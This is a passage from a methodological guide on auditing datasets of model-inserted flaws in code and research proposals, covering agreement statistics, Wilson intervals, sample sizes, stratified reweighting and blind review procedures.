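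The reviewers' instructions did not clearly separate these reasons. They listed a "defensible design choice" under "invalid", but also said to choose "ambiguous" if the reviewer couldn't confidently say which design was better. A reviewer who thought both designs were reasonable could have picked either label. "Ambiguous" also covered flaws that were real but too minor, so the label mixed doubt about whether a flaw existed with doubt about how much it mattered. Only one reviewer judged each item, so the 27 ambiguous verdicts reflect individual doubt, not disagreement between experts.

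Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern in research papers. The insertions that their annotators rejected restated an assumption, reworded a simplification or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had, so they introduced no new error.

Code has tests, but a test can require something that the specification never settled. The raters concluded that this had happened with 44 of Dong's 57 missed programs. Two other results support their conclusion. Another research team had separately listed 12 of the benchmark's tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of these were among Dong's failing programs, and the raters had called 9 of the 11 undetermined. Dong also had a model fill the gap in the specification for 32 of the missed programs, showing it the inputs on which each program failed but not the expected answers. In 23 cases, the rule it wrote contradicted the hidden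 tests entirely. A sensible way to fill such a gap may therefore differ from the test writer's.

The exact share is less certain. A third model, given a somewhat different question about the same 57 programs, rated 38 undetermined, 13 determined and 6 unclear. It rated 11 of the programs twice, and its answers on whether they were undetermined matched for only 7. No human rated any of the programs. They also contained a model's own mistakes rather than inserted flaws, but a pipeline that tampers with such tasks and keeps whatever fails a hidden test could easily have the same problem.

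Human experts have similar trouble with ordinary bug reports. In 2013, Herzig, Just and Zeller checked 7,401 reports from five software projects by hand and found that one in three reports labelled as defects did not describe one, according to *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020). *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated part of this work on 11,295 reports and found a higher rate, with a median of 42.3% mislabelled. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) reports a rate of roughly 10% to 15% in its own data and warns that reviewers may apply different standards. Different standards explain only part of the spread, since the projects also differed, but the line between a bug and a requested improvement isn't obvious.

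Written rules can help raters reach high agreement. For *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (2021), two raters classified reports from OpenStack using rules based on Herzig's guidelines. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.974 for whether a report described a bug and 0.823 for the finer question of whether the bug came from the project's own code or from outside it. Agreement was high enough that the raters then split the remaining 1,410 reports between them. However, two people can consistently apply a rule that sets the boundary in the wrong place.

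Experts also disagree about where a bug is, which bears on the description question. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, asked four people to label each changed line in 3,498 bug fixes and required at least three to agree. In production code files, 14.3% of lines fell short of that threshold, mostly because people disagreed about whether a line belonged to the fix or was an unrelated change. Herbold and colleagues also estimate that people mislabelled about 7.9% of lines by accident. These errors need a different remedy from real disagreements, because a better definition won't prevent them.

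### Measuring agreement

To find out how well the definition works, at least two auditors should judge some of the same items independently. Suppose they both judge 100 flaws, with these results:

| | Auditor B: genuine | Auditor B: not genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: genuine | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Auditor A: not genuine | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which they gave the same verdict, here (88 + 2) / 100 = 90%. That sounds good, but two auditors who each accepted 93% of items at random would also agree most of the time. Their expected agreement is

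0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.87

Cohen's kappa measures how far the auditors got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

If the auditors had instead both accepted 45 items, both rejected 45, and split on 10, raw agreement would still be 90%. But expected agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.80.

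A low kappa in a lopsided audit sample points to a real problem, though people sometimes dismiss it as a quirk of the formula. At least one auditor rejected 12 of the 100 flaws, but both rejected only 2. The noise rate depends on those rejections, and the auditors mostly disagree about them. Raw agreement is still 90%, because it also counts the 88 flaws that both accepted.

When almost every item is valid, kappa can also become unstable or undefined. In Xi and colleagues' study, two annotators judged two errors in each of 29 papers, one inserted by Gemini and one by GPT 5, and agreed on every verdict. They accepted all 29 of Gemini's errors, so expected agreement is also 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. They accepted 28 of GPT 5's errors and both rejected the other one, which gives a kappa of 1. If one annotator had accepted that error, raw agreement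 would still have been 97%, but kappa would have dropped to 0. Because the annotators rejected only one of the 58 errors, their perfect agreement is little evidence of how they would handle doubtful ones.

The same annotators also judged whether each of five models had found the inserted errors. They disagreed on 32 of 285 judgments (11%), which is close to the rate in the invented table above. Yet alpha was 0.73, because the answers were much less lopsided. The annotators agreed on one answer 63 times and on the other 190 times.

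Xie and colleagues report a low kappa caused by lopsided data and another caused by real disagreement. A model labelled the strategies an agent had used to build tests for 106 problems, and later labelled them again without seeing its first answers. The model had marked one strategy as present in 104 of the 106 problems. For that strategy, the two passes agreed 97.2% of the time, but kappa was −0.01.

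In a separate check, a second model relabelled the type of bug in 60 faulty programs. It chose the same type as the first model for only 43.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.36. These figures imply that the models would agree about 11% of the time by chance, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement rather than lopsided data. The models disagreed mostly about types of algorithmic mistake.

However, they disagreed about names, not about whether the bugs existed. Xie and colleagues had established that by running the programs, and one of them checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none. The description question should therefore ask about a flaw's mechanism and location and ignore its category. Otherwise, auditors will reject sound items because they would have called a "boundary error" an "off-by-one error".

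The simplest way to report agreement is to publish the whole two-by-two table, since readers can calculate any agreement statistic from it. Giving each auditor a few items twice is also worthwhile. If auditors often contradict themselves, as Dong's third rater did, different standards can't be the only reason they disagree with each other.

### Settling disagreements

The two auditors in the invented table disagree on 10 of 100 flaws. The noise rate is 2% if the team counts a flaw as bad only when both auditors reject it, and 12% if one rejection is enough. Every method of settling disagreements gives a rate in this range.

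Experts usually resolve disagreements through discussion, as the raters for *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* did in online meetings. Discussion works well for slips, because an auditor who overlooked a line will usually say so. But when a disagreement has no right answer, the more senior or stubborn person may win, and the final labels then look unanimous.

Some teams bring in another judge. For *Problems with SZZ and Features*, two researchers labelled each report, and a committee of three, including both of them, settled their disagreements. A single outside judge would be more independent, but would decide all the hard cases by one person's standard. In the example, one judge could move the noise rate from 2% to 12%. An extra judge won't catch mistakes that the first two auditors share, because the judge sees only the items they disagree on.

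A majority vote spreads the decision over more people, but it costs more. It also treats a three-to-one vote like a unanimous one. If the auditors split because the task doesn't specify what is required, the majority shows only which reading more of them chose.

An "ambiguous" verdict records doubt, but it can hide what the doubt was about, as it did in the proposal reviews. It also gives auditors an easy way to avoid hard decisions. The result also depends on how the team counts these verdicts. Foster and colleagues report a precision of 0.79 for Meta's detector, which rises to 0.97 if they leave out the cases in which the detector gave no clear answer.

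A combination seems best. The auditors answer the four questions independently, and the team stores those answers permanently. The auditors then discuss their differences, but change an answer only after seeing something they had missed, such as an input or a sentence in the task. If they still disagree, the item stays ambiguous, and the team notes which question they disagreed on.

### Reporting the rate twice

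The audit should then report two noise rates, one that counts ambiguous items as genuine and one that counts them as not genuine. In the sample that Ebadian and colleagues reviewed, the first rate is 8% (17 of 210) and the second is 21% (44 of 210). Neither is the rate for the full dataset, because the sample deliberately included a larger share of hard items.

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance, but it won't close a gap between the two rates that comes from an unclear definition or vague tasks. If the gap is 13 percentage points, as it was here, better instructions will probably help more than another hundred reviews.

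Reporting both rates leaves open how strict the definition should be. The four questions form a strict definition, because a flaw must break a requirement stated in the task. A broad definition would skip the requirement question when the task states no relevant requirement, and would accept the slower duplicate check and the crash on an empty list if users would care about them.

The main argument for the strict definition is fairness to the critic. If experts can reasonably defend a piece of work, a critic that raises no objection hasn't failed. Training on arguable flaws might also teach a critic to complain about every design choice. Auditors can check a stated requirement against the text, which should make their verdicts more consistent and easier to compare between datasets.

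Specifications are never complete, and a good human reviewer would mention a crash on an empty list even if the task didn't mention it. A strict definition removes many such flaws and biases the dataset towards mistakes that are easy to prove. The problem is worse for research, where few requirements are written down. Reviewers for Ebadian and colleagues rejected more of the items that the strongest models had missed, so removing the rejected items would probably make the benchmark easier. Some of those items may be subtle flaws that should have stayed, but the models may have missed others because they contained no flaw.

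Because the auditors answered the questions separately, the team can calculate the noise rate under both definitions. Suppose the auditors reviewed 300 flaws. They answered "yes" to every question for 255, and "no" on behaviour or the description for 18. Another 15 failed only because the task didn't address the issue. For the last 12, the auditors couldn't tell whether a user would care.

| Definition | Noise rate with ambiguous items counted as genuine | Noise rate with ambiguous items counted as not genuine |
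|---|---|---|
| Strict | 11% (33 of 300) | 15% (45 of 300) |
| Broad | 6% (18 of 300) | 10% (30 of 300) |

The same answers give estimates from 6% to 15% depending on the definition, so the team should choose its main definition before the review starts. The strict definition is better for a dataset that scores critics because it is fairer. The broad definition is easier to defend for training data, provided that the reference description states the condition the flaw depends on, for example "crashes if the list is empty, which the task does not rule out".

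## Drawing the sample and choosing its size

The safest default is a simple random sample, in which every flaw in the frozen dataset has the same chance of selection. An easy way to draw one is to shuffle the whole list of flaws once and take as many as needed from the top:

```python
import random

order = sorted(flaw_ids)
random.Random(2026).shuffle(order)
sample = order[:300]
```

Sorting the list and fixing the seed (here 2026) lets anyone repeat the draw. The team can try out the definition on practice items from the bottom of the shuffled list, and a planned second round can continue from item 301.

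Many datasets are stored one repository at a time, so the first 300 flaws, though easier to take, might come from two or three projects. Letting auditors choose their own items is no better, because they will probably prefer short ones.

### The interval around an estimate

In the earlier example, auditors rejected 24 of 300 flaws, so the estimated rate of bad flaws was 8%. A different random 300 might have contained 19 bad flaws, or 30. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. It doesn't account for the auditors' mistakes.

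If b of the n sampled flaws are bad and p = b / n, the usual textbook interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It is unreliable when bad flaws are rare, as they often are in an audit. One bad flaw in 50 gives a range from −1.9% to 5.9%. No bad flaws in 50 gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though 50 good items can't prove that the rest of the dataset is good.

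Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from the roughly 15% of samples that have exactly one bad item. The interval for such a sample ends just above 0.5% with 591 items and just below it with 592.

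Researchers who test AI models have the same problem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that error bars based on this kind of approximation are usually much too narrow for small, specialised benchmarks, though adequate for those with thousands of examples.

The Wilson interval avoids most of these faults. It includes every possible rate r for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from r and not from p:

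|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Solving this for r, with z = 1.96, gives

(b + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z√n / (n + z²)) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

The first term is the centre of the interval. It is roughly the share of bad flaws after adding two imaginary bad flaws and two imaginary good ones, so a sample with no bad flaws no longer implies certainty. In code:

```python
from math import sqrt

def wilson(b, n, z=1.96):
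    p = b / n
    centre = (b + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
    half = z * sqrt(n) / (n + z**2) * sqrt(p * (1 - p) + z**2 / (4 * n))
    return centre - half, centre + half
```

For 24 bad flaws in 300, the function returns a range of 5.4% to 11.6%. In a dataset of 12,000 flaws, that is about 650 to 1,400 bad ones.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they find that these two and the Agresti–Coull interval are very similar, and they prefer Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest to write down, though that hardly matters when a computer does the calculation. The Wilson interval is less reliable at extremely low rates. When the true rate is close to 0.18 / n, the interval contains it only about 84% of the time. In a sample of 100, that is a noise rate of 0.18%, which few audits would need to measure.

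A team that needs coverage never to fall below 95% can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees this but is usually wider than necessary. Names for these methods can vary, so it helps to check which formula a software package uses. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that earlier versions of its handbook used the name Agresti–Coull for what most statisticians call the Wilson method.

### How many items to review

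The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for four sample sizes and three observed noise rates.

| Items reviewed | 2% found bad | 10% found bad | 30% found bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% to 10.5% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 19.1% to 43.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| 200 | 0.8% to 5.0% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| 400 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 7.4% to 13.3% | 25.7% to 34.7% |

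A sample of 50 items is enough to detect a severe problem. If 30% of them are bad, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 19%, and the team can start repairing the pipeline without reading more. But 50 items are too few to support a published claim that noise is "about 10%", because the true rate could easily be 5% or 20%. A sample of 200 to 400 items would be more suitable for that claim.

Precision improves slowly. Going from 100 items to 400 quadruples the work but only halves the width of the interval at 10% noise, from about 12 percentage points to 6. To plan a sample, the team can guess the rate r, choose a margin d, and calculate

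n ≈ 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

The guess for r could come from a pilot of 50 items. Without a pilot, assuming r = 50% gives the largest sample size, which is 385 items for a margin of 5 percentage points.

Choosing d takes some care when noise is low. A margin of 2 percentage points is excellent if the rate is 30%, but if the rate is 2%, it leaves open whether the dataset has almost no bad flaws or twice as many as estimated. For this reason, McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for defining the margin relative to the size of the proportion. The two approaches lead to very different sample sizes:

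| Expected noise | Items for a margin of 2 percentage points | Items for a margin of half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 190 | About 750 |
| 10% | About 860 | About 140 |
| 30% | About 2,000 | About 36 |

A fixed margin usually suits training data, where a team mainly wants to know whether the noise is tolerable. A relative margin makes more sense for a benchmark where the best critics already miss very few flaws, because a noise rate of 4% instead of 2% could account for most of their remaining misses.

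Even if all 100 flaws in a sample are genuine, the noise rate (the share of all flaws that are not genuine) could still be about 3%. If the noise rate is r, the chance of drawing 100 genuine flaws in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 2.95%. By the rule of three, if all n flaws in a sample are genuine, the 95% upper limit on the noise rate is about 3 / n. To show that noise is below 1%, auditors would need a sample of about 300 flaws, all genuine.

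For a clean sample of 100, the Wilson formula gives a limit of 3.7%, slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the Wilson interval allows for errors in both directions while the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

### Dataset size and flaws that share a source

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in any of these formulas. A sample of 300 is almost as precise for 50,000 flaws as for 5,000, so there is no statistical reason to review a fixed percentage. Dataset size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the whole, perhaps more than a tenth. The team can then multiply the standard error by

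√((N − n) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of flaws in the dataset. For 200 flaws out of 500, the factor is 0.78, so the interval is 22% narrower. Reviewing all 500 would reduce it to zero, since no flaws would be left to chance.

If a tampering model inserts five flaws into a source file it has misread, all five may be spurious for the same reason. Auditing all five saves time because auditors have to understand the file only once, but the fifth verdict adds less information than a verdict on a flaw from a new file would.

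Suppose a team draws 40 files at random and reviews the five flaws in each, for a total of 200. If the verdicts within a file have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

The 200 reviews then give about as much information as 200 / 2.2 ≈ 91 independent ones. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, extends the Wilson interval to such cases by using an effective sample size in place of n. If reviewers find 10% of the flaws bad, the interval widens from 6.6%–14.9% to about 5.4%–17.9%.

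Drawing individual flaws from the shuffled list avoids the problem if the audit is only about this dataset. Each draw is random across the whole list, so the usual formulas remain valid however the flaws are grouped. Few of the sampled flaws will also share a file. In a sample of 200 from 12,000 flaws spread evenly over 2,400 files, only about seven pairs would come from the same file.

The grouping matters again if the team wants to predict the noise rate of the pipeline's future output. The files themselves are then a sample from all the files the pipeline might process, so flaws from the same file no longer count as independent evidence.

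### Comparing two inserting models

The human check by Xi and colleagues shows how imprecise estimates from a small sample can be. It found that 53 of 59 errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 from GPT 5 were valid, which gives Wilson intervals of 80% to 95% and 88% to 99%, respectively.

GPT 5 and Gemini inserted errors into the same 59 research papers, so they can be compared paper by paper. This is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap, because intervals can overlap even when the rates differ. Only papers where exactly one model's error was valid help to tell the models apart. If both of the papers with an invalid GPT 5 error also had an invalid Gemini error, four papers would favour GPT 5 and none would favour Gemini. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided 12.5% of the time. If the invalid errors were all in different papers, the split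 would be six to two, and the probability would be 29%. Neither result is strong evidence that GPT 5 inserts better errors.

Auditors would need roughly 200 errors from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between noise rates of about 3% and 10%. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models have the same noise rate.

The sample also covers only papers with an error from each model. The full dataset has 448 Gemini errors and 265 GPT 5 errors, with at most one from each model per paper, so at least 183 of the Gemini errors are in papers with no GPT 5 error. These papers may differ from the others, for instance because GPT 5 could not find an error in them hard enough to survive the filters.

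Simply pooling the two samples gives a noise rate of 8 in 118, or 6.8%. But Gemini supplied 63% of the dataset and only half of the sample. Weighting each model's rate by its share of the dataset gives

0.63 × 10.2% + 0.37 × 3.4% ≈ 7.6%

The difference is small here because the two rates are fairly close. It can be much larger when one kind of item is deliberately oversampled.

### Strata and reweighting

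Ebadian and colleagues sampled more heavily from the items that strong models got wrong. Each item in their dataset pairs an original experiment proposal with a tampered version, and a model has to choose the sounder one regardless of which is shown first. They divided the items into four strata according to how many of three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7) succeeded.

The raw valid share of 79% (166 of 210) understates the validity of the full dataset, because the hardest stratum supplied 38% of the sample but only 16% of the dataset. To correct for this, Ebadian and colleagues used post-stratification. They calculated the valid share in each stratum and then weighted it by the stratum's size in the dataset of 1,858:

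| Strong models that succeeded | Items in dataset | Reviewed | Judged valid | Estimated valid items in dataset | Share of the estimate's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) | 191 | 11% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) | 170 | 11% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 352 | 8% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) | 893 | 70% |
| Total | 1,858 | 210 | 166 (79%) | 1,606 | 100% |

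The estimated number of valid items in the first row is 290 × 52/79 ≈ 191, and the other rows use the same calculation. The total of 1,606 is 86% of 1,858.

The standard error needs the same weights. If stratum s has N_s items in the dataset and n_s in the sample, and p_s is its valid share, the standard error is

√( Σ (N_s / N)² × p_s(1 − p_s) / n_s ) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.9 points, and hence the published interval of 81% to 91%.

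The formula uses the same normal approximation as the Wald interval, so it is worth checking. The standard error matches that of a simple random sample of about 185 items. Using 185 as n in the Wilson formula also gives about 81% to 91%, so the approximation made no visible difference.

Shared sources don't seem to have mattered much either. The 1,858 items come from only 981 papers, so Ebadian and colleagues repeated the calculation with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing one to see how much the estimate varies. They drew whole papers to keep items from the same paper together, and after 4,000 rounds the interval was 81.1% to 91.0%.

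### Dividing the reviews between strata

The easiest stratum contributes 70% of the variance because it makes up more than half of the dataset but received only 41 reviews. Each verdict there represents 963 / 41 ≈ 23 items, while each verdict in the hardest stratum represents fewer than four. One more rejection in the easiest stratum would have lowered the overall estimate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in the hardest.

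There is a standard way to divide a fixed number of reviews so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Under Neyman allocation, each stratum receives reviews in proportion to

N_s × √(p_s(1 − p_s))

Larger strata therefore get more reviews, as do strata with more mixed verdicts. For the easiest stratum, the product is 963 × √(0.927 × 0.073) ≈ 251, out of a total of 580 for all four strata. Its share of the 210 reviews would be 210 × 251 / 580 ≈ 91.

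The table compares several ways to spend the 210 reviews, assuming the same valid shares as in the audit.

| Method | Reviews by stratum, hardest to easiest | Margin of the overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As carried out | 79, 43, 47, 41 | ±4.9 points |
| Simple random sample without strata | Left to chance | ±4.6 points |
| In proportion to stratum size | 33, 26, 42, 109 | ±4.4 points |
| Neyman allocation | 50, 36, 33, 91 | ±4.2 points |

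The actual allocation estimated the overall rate slightly less precisely than a simple random sample would have, and it would have needed about 286 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation. But Ebadian and colleagues describe their audit as a stress test of the most difficult items, and 79 reviews of the hardest stratum gave them a more precise estimate for that stratum than 50 would have.

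Neyman allocation depends on noise rates that a team must guess or estimate from a pilot before the audit. If a pilot of 20 items from one stratum finds no bad ones, the formula assigns that stratum no further reviews, even though its noise rate could still be as high as about 15% by the rule of three. A minimum of perhaps 30 reviews per stratum prevents this. Proportional allocation requires no guesses and achieves most of the gain in precision, so it seems the better default unless noise rates are likely to differ greatly between strata.

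Reweighting corrects only for the balance between strata. It assumes that within each stratum, the reviewed items are typical of the rest, and Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on this. This may not hold, because only 128 of the 210 reviewed items were in the final dataset. The other 82 came from a broader pool of papers chosen to suit the reviewers' expertise. Reviewers may find more or fewer faults in work they know well, and the papers may also differ.

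Using only the 128 items from the dataset would have removed this doubt but widened the interval. With the same valid shares and the same balance between strata, the margin would have grown from 4.9 to about 6.3 percentage points.

Each item had only one validator, so nobody can tell from these data how often a second expert would have reversed the verdict. Ebadian and colleagues chose to cover more items instead of collecting several verdicts on each, although they also checked some of the verdicts themselves. This was a reasonable use of scarce experts, but the interval of 81% to 91% doesn't include uncertainty about the verdicts.

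### Accepting or rejecting a batch

If a tampering model produces a new batch every week, a team may only need to decide whether each batch is good enough to use, without knowing its exact noise rate. It can set a limit in advance and accept a batch if a random sample contains no more bad flaws than that.

Any such rule can reject a good batch or accept a bad one. To calculate these risks, the team first has to define "good" and "bad". Suppose it would be happy with 5% noise but wouldn't use a batch with 15%. It reviews 100 random flaws and accepts the batch if at most nine are not genuine.

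If the true rate is 5%, the number of bad flaws in the sample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. The chance of finding ten or more is 2.8%, which is the risk of rejecting a good batch. If the true rate is 15%, the chance of finding nine or fewer is 5.5%, which is the risk of accepting a bad one. A batch with a true rate of 10% would pass 45% of the time, which is tolerable only if the team doesn't much mind whether such a batch is accepted or rejected.

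Bringing the two rates closer together requires a much larger sample. A rule that separated 5% from 10% with about the same risks would need roughly 320 items.

A rule can also be too strict. Accepting a batch only if all 59 sampled flaws are genuine keeps the risk of passing a batch with 5% noise just below 5%, but it rejects 70% of batches with only 2% noise.

Accepting a batch doesn't replace estimating its noise rate. If a batch passes the first rule with nine bad flaws, the 95% interval for its noise rate is 4.8% to 16.2%, so the team shouldn't describe it as "below 10% noise". If the team plans to publish a rate or adjust critics' scores, it should also report the interval.

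The protocol in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for accepting faults that models insert into small scientific programs. One model writes the edits and another reviews them without seeing how the first produced them. Scientific-computing researchers then check a random 20% of the pool. If they disagree with the reviewing model in more than 10% of cases, people review the whole batch.

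Falling back on full review is a good feature of this protocol because it improves a dataset that fails the check instead of discarding it. Full review is practical for a few hundred edits, but hardly for the 50,137 bugs in *SWE-smith*. However, the rule measures disagreement with the reviewing model, which isn't the same as noise, so a batch will pass if the people and the model accept the same bad edits.

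The fixed 20% also makes the rule much weaker for small batches. In a batch of 50, people check ten edits, and the batch passes if they disagree with the model on no more than one. If they would disagree on 20% of the whole batch, it would still pass about 35% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 with the same rate of disagreement, they would check 200 edits, and the batch would almost never pass. Setting a minimum number of reviews would make the check more reliable for small batches.

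To reduce cost and save time, Li and colleagues left out the reviewing model when they built a later pool with edits from three different models. The rule as written could not apply to that pool because there were no model verdicts to compare with. They acknowledge that some of the difference between the two pools may reflect lower quality.

### Stopping early and choosing suspicious items

The calculated risks hold only if the team reviews the number of items it planned. Suppose the rule calls for 100 items, but the team checks the results after the first 25 and accepts the batch if fewer than 10% are bad, which means two or fewer. A batch with 15% noise would pass this first check 25% of the time, compared with 5.5% under the original rule. Further checks at 50 and 75 items would raise the risk again.

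A team that stops because an unlucky run makes the results look bad will tend to make the opposite error and overestimate the noise. Sequential plans allow several looks at the data, but they set a separate limit for each look before the review begins. Without such a plan, the team should finish the sample, even if the answer seems obvious after 50 items.

Auditors shouldn't replace sampled items that turn out to be long or confusing, because those items are part of the dataset and may well be noisier than the rest. If auditors can't judge an item, they can answer "can't tell", which keeps it in the count.

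It can be tempting to review only suspicious items, such as flaws that every critic missed, because that is where auditors will find the most bad ones. This is a good way to clean a dataset but a poor way to measure its noise rate. Take a dataset of 12,000 flaws in which a model has marked 1,200 as suspicious. Suppose that 40% of the marked flaws are bad, along with 4% of the others. The true noise rate is

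0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 4% = 7.6%

An audit of the marked flaws alone would give a figure of 40%. A team that then removed the 480 bad ones and assumed the others were sound would leave 432 bad flaws in the dataset, nearly half of the bad flaws it started with.

The solution is to put the flaws marked as suspicious in one stratum and the rest in another, and to sample at random from both. The auditors can still review a larger share of the suspicious flaws, as long as the team records the size of each stratum and reweights the results.

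## Running the review and correcting for auditors' mistakes

Auditors' mistakes bias the estimate even when the sample is random. When most of the synthetic flaws are genuine, auditors have far more opportunities to reject a genuine flaw than to accept a false one, so a careless review often makes a dataset look noisier than it is. A well-organised review reduces these mistakes, and a team can measure and correct for those that remain.

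### Setting up the session

Auditors should know the field and have no stake in the result. Ebadian and colleagues hired 83 reviewers through an annotation vendor to cover 100 items, and nine contractors who had a PhD or were close to finishing one to cover the other 110. The vendor's reviewers had all taken graduate courses in machine learning, and Ebadian and colleagues supplied each item's research area so that the item could go to someone who knew that area. But most of the 83 can have judged only one or two items, too few to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. A handful of auditors with 50 or more items each would be easier to check.

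It also helps to keep the dataset's creators out of the review. In *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python*, Alimadadi and Gharachorlu (2026) had two examiners from outside the author team check their tool's output for equivalent edits.

Auditors should start with a few practice items. Ebadian and colleagues put one on their instructions page, with a tampered design that tuned its settings on the test data. The design also contained a harmless rewording, to show reviewers that some differences don't matter. But practising only on a genuine flaw may lead people to expect genuine flaws, so a practice set should also include an equivalent edit and a real flaw with a false description.

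For a piece of code, the session could then run as follows:

1. The auditor reads the task and checks the original against it.
2. The form shows the tampered version with the changed lines highlighted and comments removed. The auditor writes down what the change breaks, if anything, and the form locks this answer.
3. The auditor runs both versions and looks for an input on which they differ.
4. The form reveals the reference description, and the auditor tests its specific claim.
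5. The auditor answers the four questions about behaviour, requirement, consequence and description, gives evidence for each answer, and records a level of confidence.

An experiment proposal has nothing for the auditor to run, so step 2 works better as a choice between two unlabelled designs. For any kind of item, the form should hide which model inserted the flaw, how many critics found it and what other auditors decided.

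### Blind judgement or a visible description

Showing auditors the description of a flaw from the start is quicker because they know where to look. It also encourages them to agree, since a plausible description prompts people to look for reasons it might be true.

Auditors who never see the description avoid this problem, but they miss subtle flaws. A flaw that one auditor missed may still be genuine, so if the team counted every miss as a bad item, the audit would measure how hard the flaws are to notice instead of how many are genuine.

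Ebadian and colleagues combined the two approaches in a two-stage form. Reviewers first saw the research context and both designs in random order, with the differences highlighted. They chose the sounder design or marked the comparison as unclear, and gave their reasons. The form then showed them which design was the original and what flaw was intended, and they decided whether the item was valid.

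| Blind choice | Items | Judged valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 123 | 114 (93%) | 9 | 0 |
| Tampered design | 73 | 46 (63%) | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) | 4 | 4 |

The blind choices alone would have been a poor measure of noise. Reviewers picked the original in only 59% of items, and guessing would have given about 50%. Even on the 41 items that all three strong models had solved, reviewers picked the original only 27 times, but they judged 38 of the items valid after the reveal.

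The 52 items that reviewers called valid without having preferred the original are harder to interpret. Some flaws probably became obvious once the form pointed them out, while in other cases the reviewer may have deferred to the description. On the practice item, a reviewer who chose wrongly was told, "Not quite. The original (better) design was Design A." The form thus presents the original as better just before asking whether the flaw is real. A safer form would state which design contains the edit and what the description claims, without calling either design better.

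A blind choice can also bias the verdict that follows. Reviewers who picked the original have just been proved right and have little reason to question the flaw, while those who picked the tampered design can defend their choice by calling the edit a reasonable alternative. This bias could explain why all 17 invalid verdicts came from reviewers who had not picked the original, but so could accurate reviewing.

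The two-stage form still seems the best default, because it shows which verdicts depend on the description. A second auditor can then review those items without seeing the first verdict. Confidence ratings also help identify items for a second review. Among the 168 items with a rating, reviewers judged 90% valid when their confidence in the blind choice was high, 69% when it was medium and 46% when it was low.

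When an audit compares two sources, it helps to hide which source each item came from. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that finds bugs in web applications using symbolic execution, a technique that searches for inputs that break a stated condition. The paper compares the agent with a simpler method in which the same model just reads the code. One author rated 50 bugs from each method, shuffled and without labels, and judged 72% and 70% of them real. Hiding the labels was important because the reviewer knew both methods and had an obvious interest in the result. An audit that compares two tampering models can do the same with almost no extra work, although auditors will still be just as easily persuaded by a plausible description.

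### How well people recognise equivalent edits

An early experiment on four Cobol programs tested how well people recognise equivalent edits from the source code alone. Two competent programmers who didn't know the programs each classified 50 edits per program, with no time limit. Tests had already removed most of the edits that were easy to detect, and roughly 40% of the rest were equivalent. The programmers were right about 80% of the time. They misclassified 12% of the killable edits (those that some test could expose) as equivalent, and 33% of the equivalent edits as killable.

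In an audit, these would be a false rejection rate of 12% and a false acceptance rate of 33%. The conditions were difficult because the programmers worked alone and had to choose one of two answers for every edit. Auditors who can run the code and answer "can't tell" should do better.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) studied a much larger set of human judgements from Code Defenders, a teaching game in which attackers edit a Java class and defenders write tests to expose the edits. Students at the University of Passau wrote 18,223 usable mutants of ten classes over five years. Tests exposed 91% of them, and the researchers estimate that 5.75% were equivalent.

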